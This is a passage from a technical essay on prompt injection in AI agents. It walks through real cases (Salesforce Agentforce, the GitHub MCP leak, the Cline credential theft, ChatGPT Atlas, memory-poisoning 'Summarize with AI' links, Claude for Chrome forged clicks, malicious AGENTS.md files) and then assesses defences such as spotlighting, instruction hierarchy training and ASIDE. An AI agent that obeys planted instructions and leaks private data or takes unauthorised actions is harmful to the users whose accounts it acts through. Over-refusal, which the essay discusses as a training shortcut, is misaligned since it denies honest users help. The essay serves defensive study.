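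Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents on 8 September, according to the timeline in Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. It also took back the lapsed domain. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the company said its patches stop agents' output from going to untrusted addresses, and called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area".

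These patches block the route Noma used to get data out, but they don't change the form, so a stranger's submission could still lead an agent to change a record or write something misleading to a customer. Salesforce had separately begun to limit such actions in August 2025, when two notices in its *Security Advisories* required human confirmation for standard actions such as cancelling an order, resetting a password or updating a customer's contact details. The notices cite prompt injection as the reason but do not mention ForcedLeak.

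### Public issues beside private code

A GitHub user can keep some code repositories private and make others public. Anyone with a GitHub account can normally open an issue on a public one. GitHub also runs an MCP server that lets an agent work with a user's repositories.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows what can happen when one agent can access both public and private repositories. The researchers set up several private repositories and a public one, where they opened an issue containing instructions. Then, acting as the owner, they asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the public repository's open issues. The agent read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the fictional owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

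Every tool worked as intended. GitHub's own software delivered the issue, but a stranger could have written it, so it was untrusted.

Invariant ran the attack on its own demonstration repositories and reported no harm to anyone else. *Exfil through an approved tool*, published by the makers of Herkos, a security tool for agents, reports that a search found no official reply from GitHub to Invariant's report. In August 2025, however, GitHub (2025) changed its server to scan tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as credentials, and acknowledged that public issues can contain instructions meant to trick agents into disclosing such secrets. This scanning would be unlikely to stop an agent from disclosing other private information, such as a salary or a travel plan.

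The fourth case affected people outside a laboratory. Cline, an open-source coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort issues opened by the public on its GitHub repository. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could open an issue and use this agent to obtain the credentials for publishing Cline's releases. Cline removed the agent. Days later somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. The version was downloaded about 4,000 times over about eight hours before Cline withdrew it and revoked the credential. OpenClaw is not malware in itself, but whoever published that version could have installed something more harmful.

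Public issues gave attackers a route to private data in Invariant's case and to publishing software in Cline's. A developer who checks only what an agent can read would miss the risk in the Cline case.

### Product, configuration or model

The people involved disagree about what was at fault. Invariant blames the design of the whole agent system and holds that GitHub's server code has no flaw. It says GitHub cannot solve the problem alone by patching the server, because any agent that uses the server is exposed. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that developers can avoid the attack by checking each action before approving it, and that Claude Desktop, used in the demonstration, asks for this approval by default. Invariant responds that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching.

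Limiting which repositories the agent could access would have helped more. Defra's *GitHub Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from a UK government department, requires access tokens that cover specific repositories instead of everything the department owns. An agent whose token covered only the public game could not have read the private projects, whatever instructions the issue contained. Invariant recommends a similar software rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. Either measure hinders a programmer whose task involves two repositories.

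Aim's statements about EchoLeak differ on whether other settings could have helped. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, which would make it a fault in the product. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, which suggests that another configuration might have been safer. Microsoft's repair fits Ravia's version better, since it changed the service and required no action from customers.

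The attacks also depended on the model, because they would have failed if it had never followed instructions in an email or an issue. Gruss thinks a lasting fix may come from models that better separate instructions from data, or from mandatory controls in the applications around them. Invariant is less hopeful about training, because training cannot anticipate the security requirements of every deployment. The owner of two repositories might want text copied from one to the other, and the text itself doesn't show whether that is allowed. Invariant's experiment shows that one well-trained model of 2025 could fail in this way, but it doesn't establish a failure rate or show how newer models would behave.

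All three positions can be right, because a token with narrower permissions, a blocked route for sending data out or a more resistant model could each have stopped the attack. For a developer, though, the most useful fact is where the text came from, and the software already had that information. GitHub had a record of which account opened the issue, Microsoft's mail system could tell outside mail from inside mail, and Salesforce's database could record that a lead came from a web form. The model needed that information to judge the text, and so did any software controlling what the model was allowed to do next.

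### Labelling each item by its author

The fix is to label each item in a store by who wrote it. For mail, Reddy and Gujral propose sorting retrieved material into tiers by origin and answering from one tier at a time, excluding outside material unless the user asks for it. They argue that this design would block EchoLeak. However, they ran no tests, and in their own table of expected results they list the measure as stopping the scope violation but not the automatic leak. Using one tier at a time would also make some ordinary questions awkward to answer, such as whether a supplier's email agrees with the internal project plan.

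In December 2025, GitHub put a version of this idea into use by adding an optional "lockdown mode" to its MCP server (GitHub, 2025). In public repositories, the mode shows an agent only content from people with push access, meaning permission to change the repository's code. If an agent requests an issue opened by someone without push access, the server returns an error. If the person who opened the issue has push access, the server returns the issue but leaves out comments from people who don't. Private repositories work as before. The mode would have kept Invariant's planted issue out of the context if the user had switched it on, so GitHub could do more on the server than Invariant had suggested.

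Hiding strangers' text doesn't work when an agent's task is to read it. GitHub's documentation for its automated agent workflows recognises this by listing tasks, such as sorting new issues and detecting spam, for which developers can switch lockdown off if they have other safety controls. Cline's agent was sorting new issues, so an author filter would have hidden most of the text it needed to read.

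A label based on the author can also be wrong if the check on the author's identity or access fails. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a flaw in lockdown mode on servers with several users. The server stored the first user's identity and access rights and reused them for later users, so it could wrongly treat a stranger's content as safe. Aikido, a security company, lists a separate fault in how the server decided who had push access. Version 1.0.3 fixed that fault. A developer who labels content by author therefore needs to test the identity check as carefully as any other access control.

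The shop's support assistant has the same problem as Cline's agent, because it has to read tickets and most of them come from strangers. Suppose a supplier recalls a batch of kettles. A warehouse manager logs in and files a ticket telling colleagues to refund kettles from that batch without waiting for customers to return them. The same day, a stranger emails the shop, and the email becomes a second ticket that repeats the manager's instruction almost word for word, but with a different batch number. The assistant can't tell from the wording which ticket came from someone allowed to set refund rules.

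| Labelling rule | The manager's ticket | The stranger's ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ticket store trusted | The assistant applies the recall rule | The assistant applies a refund rule that a stranger wrote |
| Whole ticket store untrusted | The assistant ignores a rule that the manager was entitled to set | The assistant treats the sentence as a claim |
| Each ticket labelled by its author | The assistant applies the rule, within the developer's refund cap | The assistant treats the sentence as a claim and checks it against the shop's own recall notice |

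In the inventory, the shop marked all ticket text untrusted. That was right while customers wrote every ticket, and it is still the safe default if the shop can't establish who wrote one. Once staff also file tickets, the shop can split the entry into staff tickets and customer tickets, so that the application can follow the manager's instructions without also following those of strangers.

The software should identify the author from the login that created the ticket, not from the name in the signature or the address in an email's "from" line. The sender can write any name in a signature and can sometimes forge the address. If the manager sends the recall notice by ordinary email from a phone, the software should label it untrusted and ask the manager to log in and confirm it. Confirming takes the manager a minute, and without that check a forged notice could lead the shop to refund every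 kettle in a batch.

A ticket can also have more than one author. If the stranger replies to the manager's ticket, the software should label the reply separately and leave the manager's text trusted, much as GitHub's server filters comments one by one. If a colleague quotes the customer in a staff comment, the quoted words are still untrusted, but the login identifies only the colleague. To label them correctly, the ticket system would need a quotation feature that records the original author.

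## Outside text that arrives as the user's or developer's own words

Applications usually give the user's authority to anything in the message box and the developer's authority to anything in a file of developer guidance. They treat the channel, the route by which text arrived, as proof of who wrote it. But either place can contain text that someone else wrote, just as a comment posted from a person's account can contain sentences that person didn't write.

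When software delivers a stranger's text as the user's message, better training of the model does little to correct the error, because a model that faithfully follows its users will also follow the stranger's instructions. Anthropic warns users of its browser extension about a different error, in which Claude may mistake instructions hidden in a web page for "legitimate requests from you". There, the software delivers the text as web content and the model misjudges it.

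### The ChatGPT Atlas address bar

In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Its address bar accepts either a web address or a request to ChatGPT, so the software has to work out which one it has received. *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) reports that Atlas opened the page if the text passed a check for valid web addresses, and otherwise sent the text to ChatGPT as the user's request.

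Jordà works at NeuralTrust, a company that sells security for AI agents. Its researchers wrote text that contained an instruction and looked like a web address at a glance, but failed the check. A web page could put such text behind a "copy link" button, and a visitor might paste it into the address bar expecting a page to open. In the demonstration, Atlas followed the instruction and opened NeuralTrust's website.

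That result was harmless, and the attack needs a person to paste the text. Jordà also gives a hypothetical example of abuse, an instruction to delete files from the user's Google Drive. The wrong label could make such abuse easier, because an application may check a user's own request less strictly than text from a web page.

### Where unrecognised input should go

The failed check in Atlas showed only that the text was not a web address, not who had written it. A category for "everything else" will collect mistyped addresses, damaged links and strangers' text along with real requests, so it should not have the most authority.

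Most browsers handle the same situation more safely. They commonly run a web search on plain text, whereas Atlas treated it as a prompt by default, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say*. Any such rule will sometimes misclassify text, so the designer should compare the harm each mistake can do. A user whose request is run as a search has to ask again, but a user may lose data if the browser passes a stranger's instruction to an agent that can use their accounts. The fallback should therefore be the less trusted category.

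People use Atlas because they can type requests into the bar, and most text that isn't an address probably is a request. Jordà proposes that Atlas refuse ambiguous text instead of silently turning it into a prompt, and that users choose explicitly between navigating and asking. Refusing ambiguous text would rarely inconvenience users, since an ordinary question doesn't look like a broken web address. Jordà also suggests treating every prompt from the bar as untrusted and asking the user to confirm any use of tools. That would protect users from more attacks, but it would also interrupt them during tasks they had typed themselves.

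The support assistant could have the same fault. Suppose its message box accepts either a request or an order number, and an employee pastes in what looks like an order number from a customer's ticket. If the number is malformed, the software should report an error rather than send the customer's text to the model as the employee's request.

NeuralTrust found the problem and published it on the same day, 24 October 2025, so OpenAI had no time to respond before publication. News reports on the finding, including The Hacker News (2025), quoted OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, calling prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem". His statement was not a reply to NeuralTrust, since Willison (2025) had posted it two days earlier in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*.

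Stuckey listed several safeguards, including a mode in which the agent works without the user's logins and another that requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites. These can limit the damage from a mislabelled request, but they don't correct the label. OpenAI's longer account of its work on Atlas, published in December 2025, describes prompt injection as malicious instructions embedded in content the agent processes. A defence that looks only at such content would miss an instruction that entered through the address bar. OpenAI's advice to users is more widely useful, and includes having the agent ask for confirmation before it sends messages or makes payments (Nolan, 2025).

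### Links that fill in the user's message

The person using Atlas had to paste something, but most major AI assistants also accept links that open the assistant with a message already filled in. These links have honest uses, such as a help page that offers readers a ready-made question. However, the assistant receives the message in the user's role, even though the person who made the link wrote it.

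In February 2026 Microsoft published a study of companies that use such links to promote themselves. A typical company put a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. Clicking the button opened an assistant with a message containing instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Visitors could tell from the button's label that it would request a summary, but they had to inspect the link to find the second instruction.

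Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic. They found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All of the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to free tools that generate the buttons. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

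The study is good evidence that businesses tried to influence assistants in this way, but it provides much less evidence about whether they succeeded. The researchers counted different prompts, not clicks, so their total doesn't show how many people each prompt reached. They don't report how many assistants saved the instruction or how many later recommendations it changed. Their example of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a biased recommendation is hypothetical. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

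Microsoft concludes that the practice is probably already widespread. Thirty-one companies are weak evidence for that, although a search of email would miss any button that people saw only on a website. The count isn't enough to tell whether the practice does much harm or little.

The links also show why an application needs to know what a click authorised. Someone who clicks "Summarize" has asked only for a summary. If the software records the company's whole message as the user's, the assistant may save a preference the user never expressed, which can affect later conversations. Microsoft adds that an assistant that accepts a site as authoritative may also trust comments left there by strangers.

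In Copilot, Microsoft filters known injection patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets users see and delete what the assistant has saved. The separation can work on these links only if the software treats the pre-filled message as outside content. If it labels everything in the message box as the user's instructions, it will give the company's words that label too.

### Clicks that no person made

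An application can also correctly identify who wrote a prompt but misidentify who requested it. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude read and act on web pages through the user's existing logins. In spring 2026, the security company LayerX found that the extension accepted instructions from any script running on the claude.ai website. Other extensions can run scripts there, so a malicious one could give Claude instructions. In May, Anthropic limited outside scripts to starting nine fixed tasks, whose wording they could not change. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

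Manifold Security then looked at how the tasks start and published its findings in July 2026. The user starts a task by clicking a button on claude.ai. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension did not check the mark, so another extension could start one of the nine tasks with a scripted click. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) describes the general problem as an inability to tell a user asking for help from a malicious script asking on the user's behalf.

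Labelling the text by its author would not have prevented this. Anthropic had written all nine prompts, so the text was trustworthy, but the user had not asked Claude to act on it.

The flaw affected only people who had another extension that was malicious or compromised and could run scripts on claude.ai. By default, Claude also asked the user to approve the task before it read anything. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 with this default setting, and 9.6 for users who let Claude act without asking. Manifold reproduced the flaw with three Claude models, as one would expect if the error was in the extension's code.

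Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day but later closed the report, saying that its record of LayerX's finding already covered the underlying problem and that this earlier report "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version released on 7 July and confirmed that the check was still missing. Anthropic had not responded publicly by 14 July.

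Ax Sharma, the Manifold researcher who found the flaw, believes one extra line of code would fix it, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*. Anthropic had a point in treating the click as a symptom, since the extension would still trust the website too much even with that line. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic shipped eight releases without such a small check while the complete fix was pending.

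In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced a classifier that blocks any action that doesn't match the user's original request. The announcement does not mention the click check. If the extension still accepted a forged click as a request to read Gmail, the classifier might well allow it, because reading Gmail would match the request. In Anthropic's tests with its safeguards on, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against Claude Opus 5. Those results are encouraging, but the attacks were instructions hidden in web content, so the tests don't measure how the extension handles a forged request.

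Other companies have made similar mistakes. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports research on five browser products, including Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Claude in Chrome. In each, the assistant took commands from one trusted web page that another extension could take over. Google and Microsoft have since fixed the flaws in their browsers.

In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman applied the same reasoning in November 2026 to Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks to Claude's desktop application from another device. Weizman argues that a signed-in web session is not enough to show that the user authorised a command. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), Anthropic accepted the finding as valid, closed it as a duplicate and told the researchers it would retire the feature.

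### Project instruction files

Strangers can also write text that an application treats as the developer's instructions. Coding agents load project instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and treat them much like guidance from the developer. This is useful because programmers don't have to explain in every session how to run the tests or which parts of the code to leave alone. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) calls the files "indispensable", and OpenAI's rules allow them implicit authority.

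However, an agent loads an instruction file because of its name and location. *Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, found that every agent it examined kept its instruction files in the workspace, the folder that holds the project. Anyone who supplied the folder could include such a file and instruct the agent. The study classes this as direct prompt injection, even though the attacker is not the user, because the file enters the context as instructions rather than as material to process.

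*Takedown* assumes an attacker who controls the whole workspace, which it acknowledges is a strong assumption and presents as a worst case. That attacker has to persuade a programmer to work in a folder the attacker prepared. Programmers do download strangers' projects, though, and the 2026 paper on package attacks describes one that needs only a stranger's instruction file. A programmer downloads the file to guide an agent, which then adds a software package of the attacker's choosing to the code it writes. Both papers describe researchers' experiments, so they show that such attacks are possible, not how often they happen.

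*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) classes AGENTS.md as untrusted, along with the README, code comments and command output. Its proposed fix, CapScope, is for agents whose surrounding software controls every tool call and keeps a separate store of capabilities for each session. As in Hardy's remedy for the compiler, permission comes from holding a capability, so a sentence in a file can't create it. The paper focuses mostly on shell commands, because an unrestricted command can read secrets, install packages or reach the network with all of the user's privileges.

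This is a research design, and a product's developers would still have to decide how far the model should follow the file. They could let the file govern how the agent writes code but not what the agent is permitted to do, much as the shop's refund page governs only refunds. That would stop a file from granting the agent network access, but it would not stop the package attack, because choosing packages is part of writing code. The application would need a separate check on new packages, such as a list the team has approved.

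An application can also find out more about who wrote an instruction file before following it. It could show the user the file when they first open an unfamiliar project, ask whether to follow it, and ask again if the file changes. For a shared project, the hosting service's record of who approved a change is better evidence than the author's name stored with the change, because Git lets people enter any name. When an agent reviews an outsider's proposed change, it should use the instruction file from the version the team has already accepted. Otherwise the outsider could rewrite the reviewer's instructions in that change.

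### Checking the act and the author

In the shop, an employee's login tells the software whose account a request came through. The software needs further evidence about who wrote the text and whether the employee meant to send it. Much of that evidence is already available when the request arrives:

| How the request arrives | What the software can tell | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The employee types it | The text was entered by hand in the employee's session | Treat it as the employee's request, within the developer's limits |
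| The employee types a request and pastes in a customer's email | Which part the employee pasted | Follow the typed part and mark the rest as quoted |
| A link opens the assistant with a message filled in | The message came from the link | Show the message and its source, and wait for the employee to send it |
| A script clicks "Deal with this ticket" | The browser marks the click as a script's | Reject the click |
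| A malformed order number arrives in the message box | The text looks like an order number but fails the check | Report an error and send nothing to the model |

Before a sensitive action, the software should also ask the employee to confirm exactly what the assistant is about to do. "Refund £40 to this customer for order 1182?" is better than "Allow the assistant to continue?" because the employee can compare the details with the ticket. The confirmation also has to appear somewhere the source of the request can't control. In Weizman's Dispatch test, the approval buttons were on the same web page as the forged request, so the script could approve its own request. The shop could put the confirmation in its payment system instead. It should reserve this step for actions such as refunds, so that employees keep reading the questions.

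Showing a pre-filled message lets the employee notice a request they didn't make. If they read the message and press send, they have adopted the request as their own. Some employees will press send without reading, especially if the message is long. Pressing send should therefore be enough to authorize a ticket summary, but a refund or a saved note needs separate confirmation.

Pasted text needs a label because even the person who pastes it may not know what it contains. Soon after Atlas appeared, one user showed that buttons on a web page could secretly change what people had copied (Fortune, 2025). The software can put pasted text in a quotation block, and text in such a block has no authority by default under OpenAI's rules. An employee who pastes in a customer's email and types "draft a reply to this" will still get a draft, because the instruction is in the typed part.

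The rule will sometimes mislabel a user's own instructions. An employee may write a long request in another program and paste it into the assistant, which would then treat it as quoted material. A button marked "These are my instructions" would let the employee correct the label with one click after looking at the text, and the software would record that the employee had chosen to give the text authority.

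## Telling the model which text to trust

The shop's software may record that an employee typed one passage and a stranger emailed another, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens, so the software has to express the difference in a form the model can use. Developers can put marks around untrusted text or alter the text itself. Companies that train models can also teach a model what each role means, or change the numbers that represent each token inside the model.

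### Delimiters and escaping

The simplest way to label a ticket is to put delimiters, such as quotation marks or XML tags, at its beginning and end and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them.

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this helped. The Microsoft team generated 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply. About 60% succeeded against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and a warning in the prompt made little difference. Combining the warning with delimiters around the document cut the rate by about half. They still advise against relying on delimiters, because anyone who learns which marks a developer uses can write them into a document and make the quotation appear to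 end early.

Escaping the untrusted text deals with any delimiters copied into it. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, use reserved tokens as delimiters and delete any text in the data that would turn into one. Their filter runs until it finds nothing more to delete, because deleting one delimiter can join the characters on either side into another.

Escaping guarantees the format of the prompt, but not how the model will respond to it. A conventional program ignores a slightly wrong tag, whereas a model may respond to anything that resembles a tag. When Chen and colleagues attacked a Llama model without their defence, the most effective near-copy of a delimiter worked 96% of the time, as often as an exact copy. After they trained the model on the reserved tokens, near-copies worked 1% of the time. Delimiters therefore work best when the model has learned them in training, which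 is a good reason to use the format the model's provider recommends.

### Spotlighting

Hines and colleagues use the name "spotlighting" for a family of methods that includes delimiting and two ways of changing the untrusted text itself. Datamarking puts a special character between the words, so that "My kettle arrived broken" becomes "My^kettle^arrived^broken". Encoding rewrites the whole text in a scheme such as base64, which represents data with 64 ordinary characters, and the model has to decode it. In both cases the developer explains the change in the instructions and tells the model not to obey the changed text. Both changes label every line of a long document, whereas a delimiter may be thousands of words from the text it labels.

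In the 2024 experiments, datamarking reduced successful attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo from about 50% to 3.1% when the model summarised a document. When it answered questions about a document, 8.0% of attacks still succeeded. Encoding reduced the two rates to 0.0% and 1.8%. The paper's summary reports a fall from over 50% to below 2%, but for GPT-3.5-Turbo only encoding achieved that. Encoding also made the model much worse at ordinary language tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommend it only for more capable models, which at the time meant GPT-4. Datamarking did no measurable harm on four standard benchmarks.

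These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and the attacks were variations on one simple request, not tailored to the defence. Hines and colleagues did consider an attacker who knows the marking character, and suggested choosing a new random marker for each prompt. A single guess at a marker of *k* characters drawn from a set of *N* has a 1 in *N*<sup>*k*</sup> chance of being right, or about 1 in 312 million for five characters from a set of 50. This makes the marker hard to forge, but a model can still follow an instruction that carries the correct marker.

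Hines and colleagues acknowledge that they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works, but they suspect that it moves marked text into a different region of the model's internal representation. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers another explanation. Google inserted markers into emails every eight characters and found that the defence worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, which made the model less likely to recognise it as an instruction. On that account, spotlighting makes an injection harder to read but doesn't make its source clearer, so some of the benefit may disappear as models get better at reading broken text.

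### Training on an instruction hierarchy

A company can train its model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of instructions by precedence. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed one in 2024, with system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini and later added a level for developers. The role tag serves as the trust label, and training determines how the model treats text with each tag.

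Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule with sets. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be every response the model could give, and let *C*<sub>i</sub> be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th role, counting down from system to tool. At each step:

- if *B*<sub>i−1</sub> and *C*<sub>i</sub> have any responses in common, *B*<sub>i</sub> is the set of those responses;
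- if they have none, *B*<sub>i</sub> is the same as *B*<sub>i−1</sub>, and the model ignores the lower role's instruction.

Suppose the shop's developer caps refunds at £50. The assistant should follow an employee's request for a £40 refund, which is within the cap, but should still apply the cap if the employee requests £80.

If a model applied this rule literally to tool messages, it would follow any instruction in a ticket that didn't conflict with a higher-priority one, such as a request to copy the reply to a second address. The Model Spec rules this out by giving tool output no authority.

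*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) treats tool output as information for the user's task. A model fails the test if it obeys an instruction in that output, even when it could also have completed the task.

Many applications also need more distinctions than role tags provide. The shop's refund page has authority over refunds only, and no role tag expresses that, so the developer has to describe the exception in words. Models are less reliable with these finer distinctions. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), leading models got about 40% of tasks right when given up to 12 levels of privilege.

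### How OpenAI built IH-Challenge

IH-Challenge, which OpenAI released in March 2026, is a set of training tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three problems with simpler versions of this approach. A model might fail a task because the instructions were complicated, even though it had identified which source took priority. A second model, used as a judge, could reward the wrong response. Models also learned shortcuts, of which the classic example is over-refusal. If every training conversation that mentions a password is an attempt to steal it, a model can get the full reward by refusing whenever the word appears, without learning anything about roles. It then refuses honest users as well.

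Each IH-Challenge task starts with a simple instruction in a high-priority role, such as "Only answer 'Yes' or 'No'", and leaves a blank for a lower-priority message. A short Python program checks only whether the response follows the high-priority instruction, so it works whatever the lower-priority message contains. A language model drafts the tasks, along with sample responses that should pass or fail. The researchers discard any task whose program doesn't correctly separate the passing samples from the failing ones, and review the rest by hand.

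During training, another model fills in the blank with a message meant to make the model in training break the higher instruction. It tries the message, checks whether the Python program passed the response, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The attacking model never changes, but its messages get harder because the model it tests them on keeps improving.

One family of tasks discourages over-refusal with requests that look forbidden but are allowed. For example, the higher-priority message may give a password and state that it isn't confidential. A model that refuses to reveal it fails the task.

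Guo and colleagues tested how much these tasks mattered by training a model without them. On robustness alone, that model looked slightly better, averaging 95.7% against 94.1% for the model trained on everything. But it was worse overall, scoring 83.1% instead of 95.0% on tests of wrongful refusal, where higher is better, and 61.3% instead of 77.3% on helpfulness in safety-related conversations.

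### What the training improved

OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on the full set and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Its average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The paper gives these figures for individual tests:

| Benchmark | Sources in conflict | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Password | System and user | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Password | Developer and user | 98% | 100% |
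| TensorTrust | System and user | 86% | 94% |
| TensorTrust | Developer and user | 76% | 91% |
| RealGuardrails (distractors) | System and user | 88% | 95% |
| RealGuardrails (handwritten) | System and user | 82% | 89% |
| System IFEval | System and user | 92% | 96% |
| Tutor Jailbreak | System and user | 96% | 99% |
| Tutor Jailbreak | Developer and user | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAI's internal conversations | System and user | 84% | 95% |
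| OpenAI's internal conversations | System and developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal conversations | Developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | User and tool output | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 | Several, including tool output | 88% | 91% |

Most of these tests differ from the training tasks, and many need a language model to grade them, so the improvement isn't just practice on familiar questions. But the improvement is uneven, with no gain on conflicts between the system and the developer. The two results that matter most for an application that reads outsiders' text are a 56-point gain on OpenAI's own set of fixed prompt injections, which was the largest gain on any test, and a 3-point gain on CyberSecEval 2.

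The training made the model worse on some measures. GPT-5-Mini-R gave a better answer than o1, an older OpenAI model, to 66% of users' questions, down from 71%, and its score for preferred response style fell from 46% to 40%. Its results in science and mathematics hardly changed. People who kept revising their attacks still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%.

Training also changes how useful a developer's own warnings are. Guo and colleagues tried repeating the higher-priority instruction after the lower-priority one, and adding a description of the hierarchy to the system message. These measures could help protect GPT-5-Mini while slightly reducing its ability. With GPT-5-Mini-R, they reduced ability more and gave less protection, and some made the model less robust.

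McCauley and colleagues also found that the effect of a warning depends on the model. Across 32 model configurations, a detailed warning about tool output raised average resistance to instructions in that output from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5%. A developer therefore can't assume that a warning copied from another application will have any effect.

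Researchers are still finding gaps in what hierarchy training covers. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) adds training examples in which the system and user messages each ask the model to process the other. The system message might tell the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Few real users would write this, but the model can't obey both messages, so to succeed it must work out which is the instruction and which is the text to process. Training on such examples improved results on four benchmarks whose conflicts did not appear in training.

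### Building the label into the input

Hines and colleagues compare prompts to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same wire as callers' voices. Some callers imitated the tones to make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, and several research designs try to give language models a similar separate channel.

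StruQ takes the instruction and the data as separate inputs and joins them with reserved tokens. It trains the model on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data, where the correct answer responds only to the original instruction. After this training, every hand-written attack tested succeeded 2% of the time or less, with little or no loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Attacks optimised by computer against the model succeeded much more often. One method, which uses the model's internal calculations to search for effective text, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%.

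*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traces this weakness to the training objective. For an input *x* that contains an injection, StruQ's training minimises −log *p*(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*), where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the answer to the legitimate instruction. This makes *y*<sub>w</sub> more likely, but a model has so many possible responses that the answer to the injected instruction, *y*<sub>l</sub>, need not become much less likely. SecAlign shows the model both answers and trains it to prefer *y*<sub>w</sub> to *y*<sub>l</sub>. Hand-written attacks then failed every time, and optimised ones mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time.

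*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) adapts the method for agents. It varies where the injection appears in the data, which should make it harder for a model to learn a shortcut such as ignoring the last paragraph. It also takes both answers from the model's own earlier output, so that training changes as little as possible besides how the model responds to injections.

StruQ and SecAlign mark only where the data begins and ends, so the word "refund" in a ticket enters the model exactly as it would in an employee's request. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) represents the word differently in each place. A model first turns every token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates those of data by 90 degrees. To do this, it takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The rotation adds no parameters,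 and a developer can apply it to an existing model and then train that model on ordinary examples so that it adapts.

The surrounding software decides which tokens to rotate based on where they came from. A customer can write anything in a ticket, including a perfect copy of a delimiter, without changing how the software labels it. But if the software mistakes a stranger's text for the user's, as the Atlas address bar did, ASIDE will pass that mistake on to the model.

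Zverev and colleagues compared ASIDE with delimiters and a prompt explaining them, using six models. None of the models was trained to resist attacks. On a test of whether models carry out instructions but leave data alone, ASIDE improved scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The drop on the second set varied widely between models. Mistral 7B went from 33.4% to 9.6%, but Llama 2 7B only from 44.3% to 43.7%.

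A further experiment gives good reason to think that the rotation itself makes the model less likely to follow injected text. Zverev and colleagues took a trained ASIDE model and gave the injected text the unrotated embeddings of an instruction. The model then followed the same words almost twice as often. The evidence so far covers only single exchanges and models with up to about 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. An agent such as the support assistant reads several tool results in a row and writes its own text between them, a case that Zverev and colleagues leave to future work.

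### Role confusion

A role tag can protect an application only if the model uses it to work out where text came from. Ye and colleagues used role probes to test whether models do this. A role probe is a simple statistical classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict which role the model assigns to each token.

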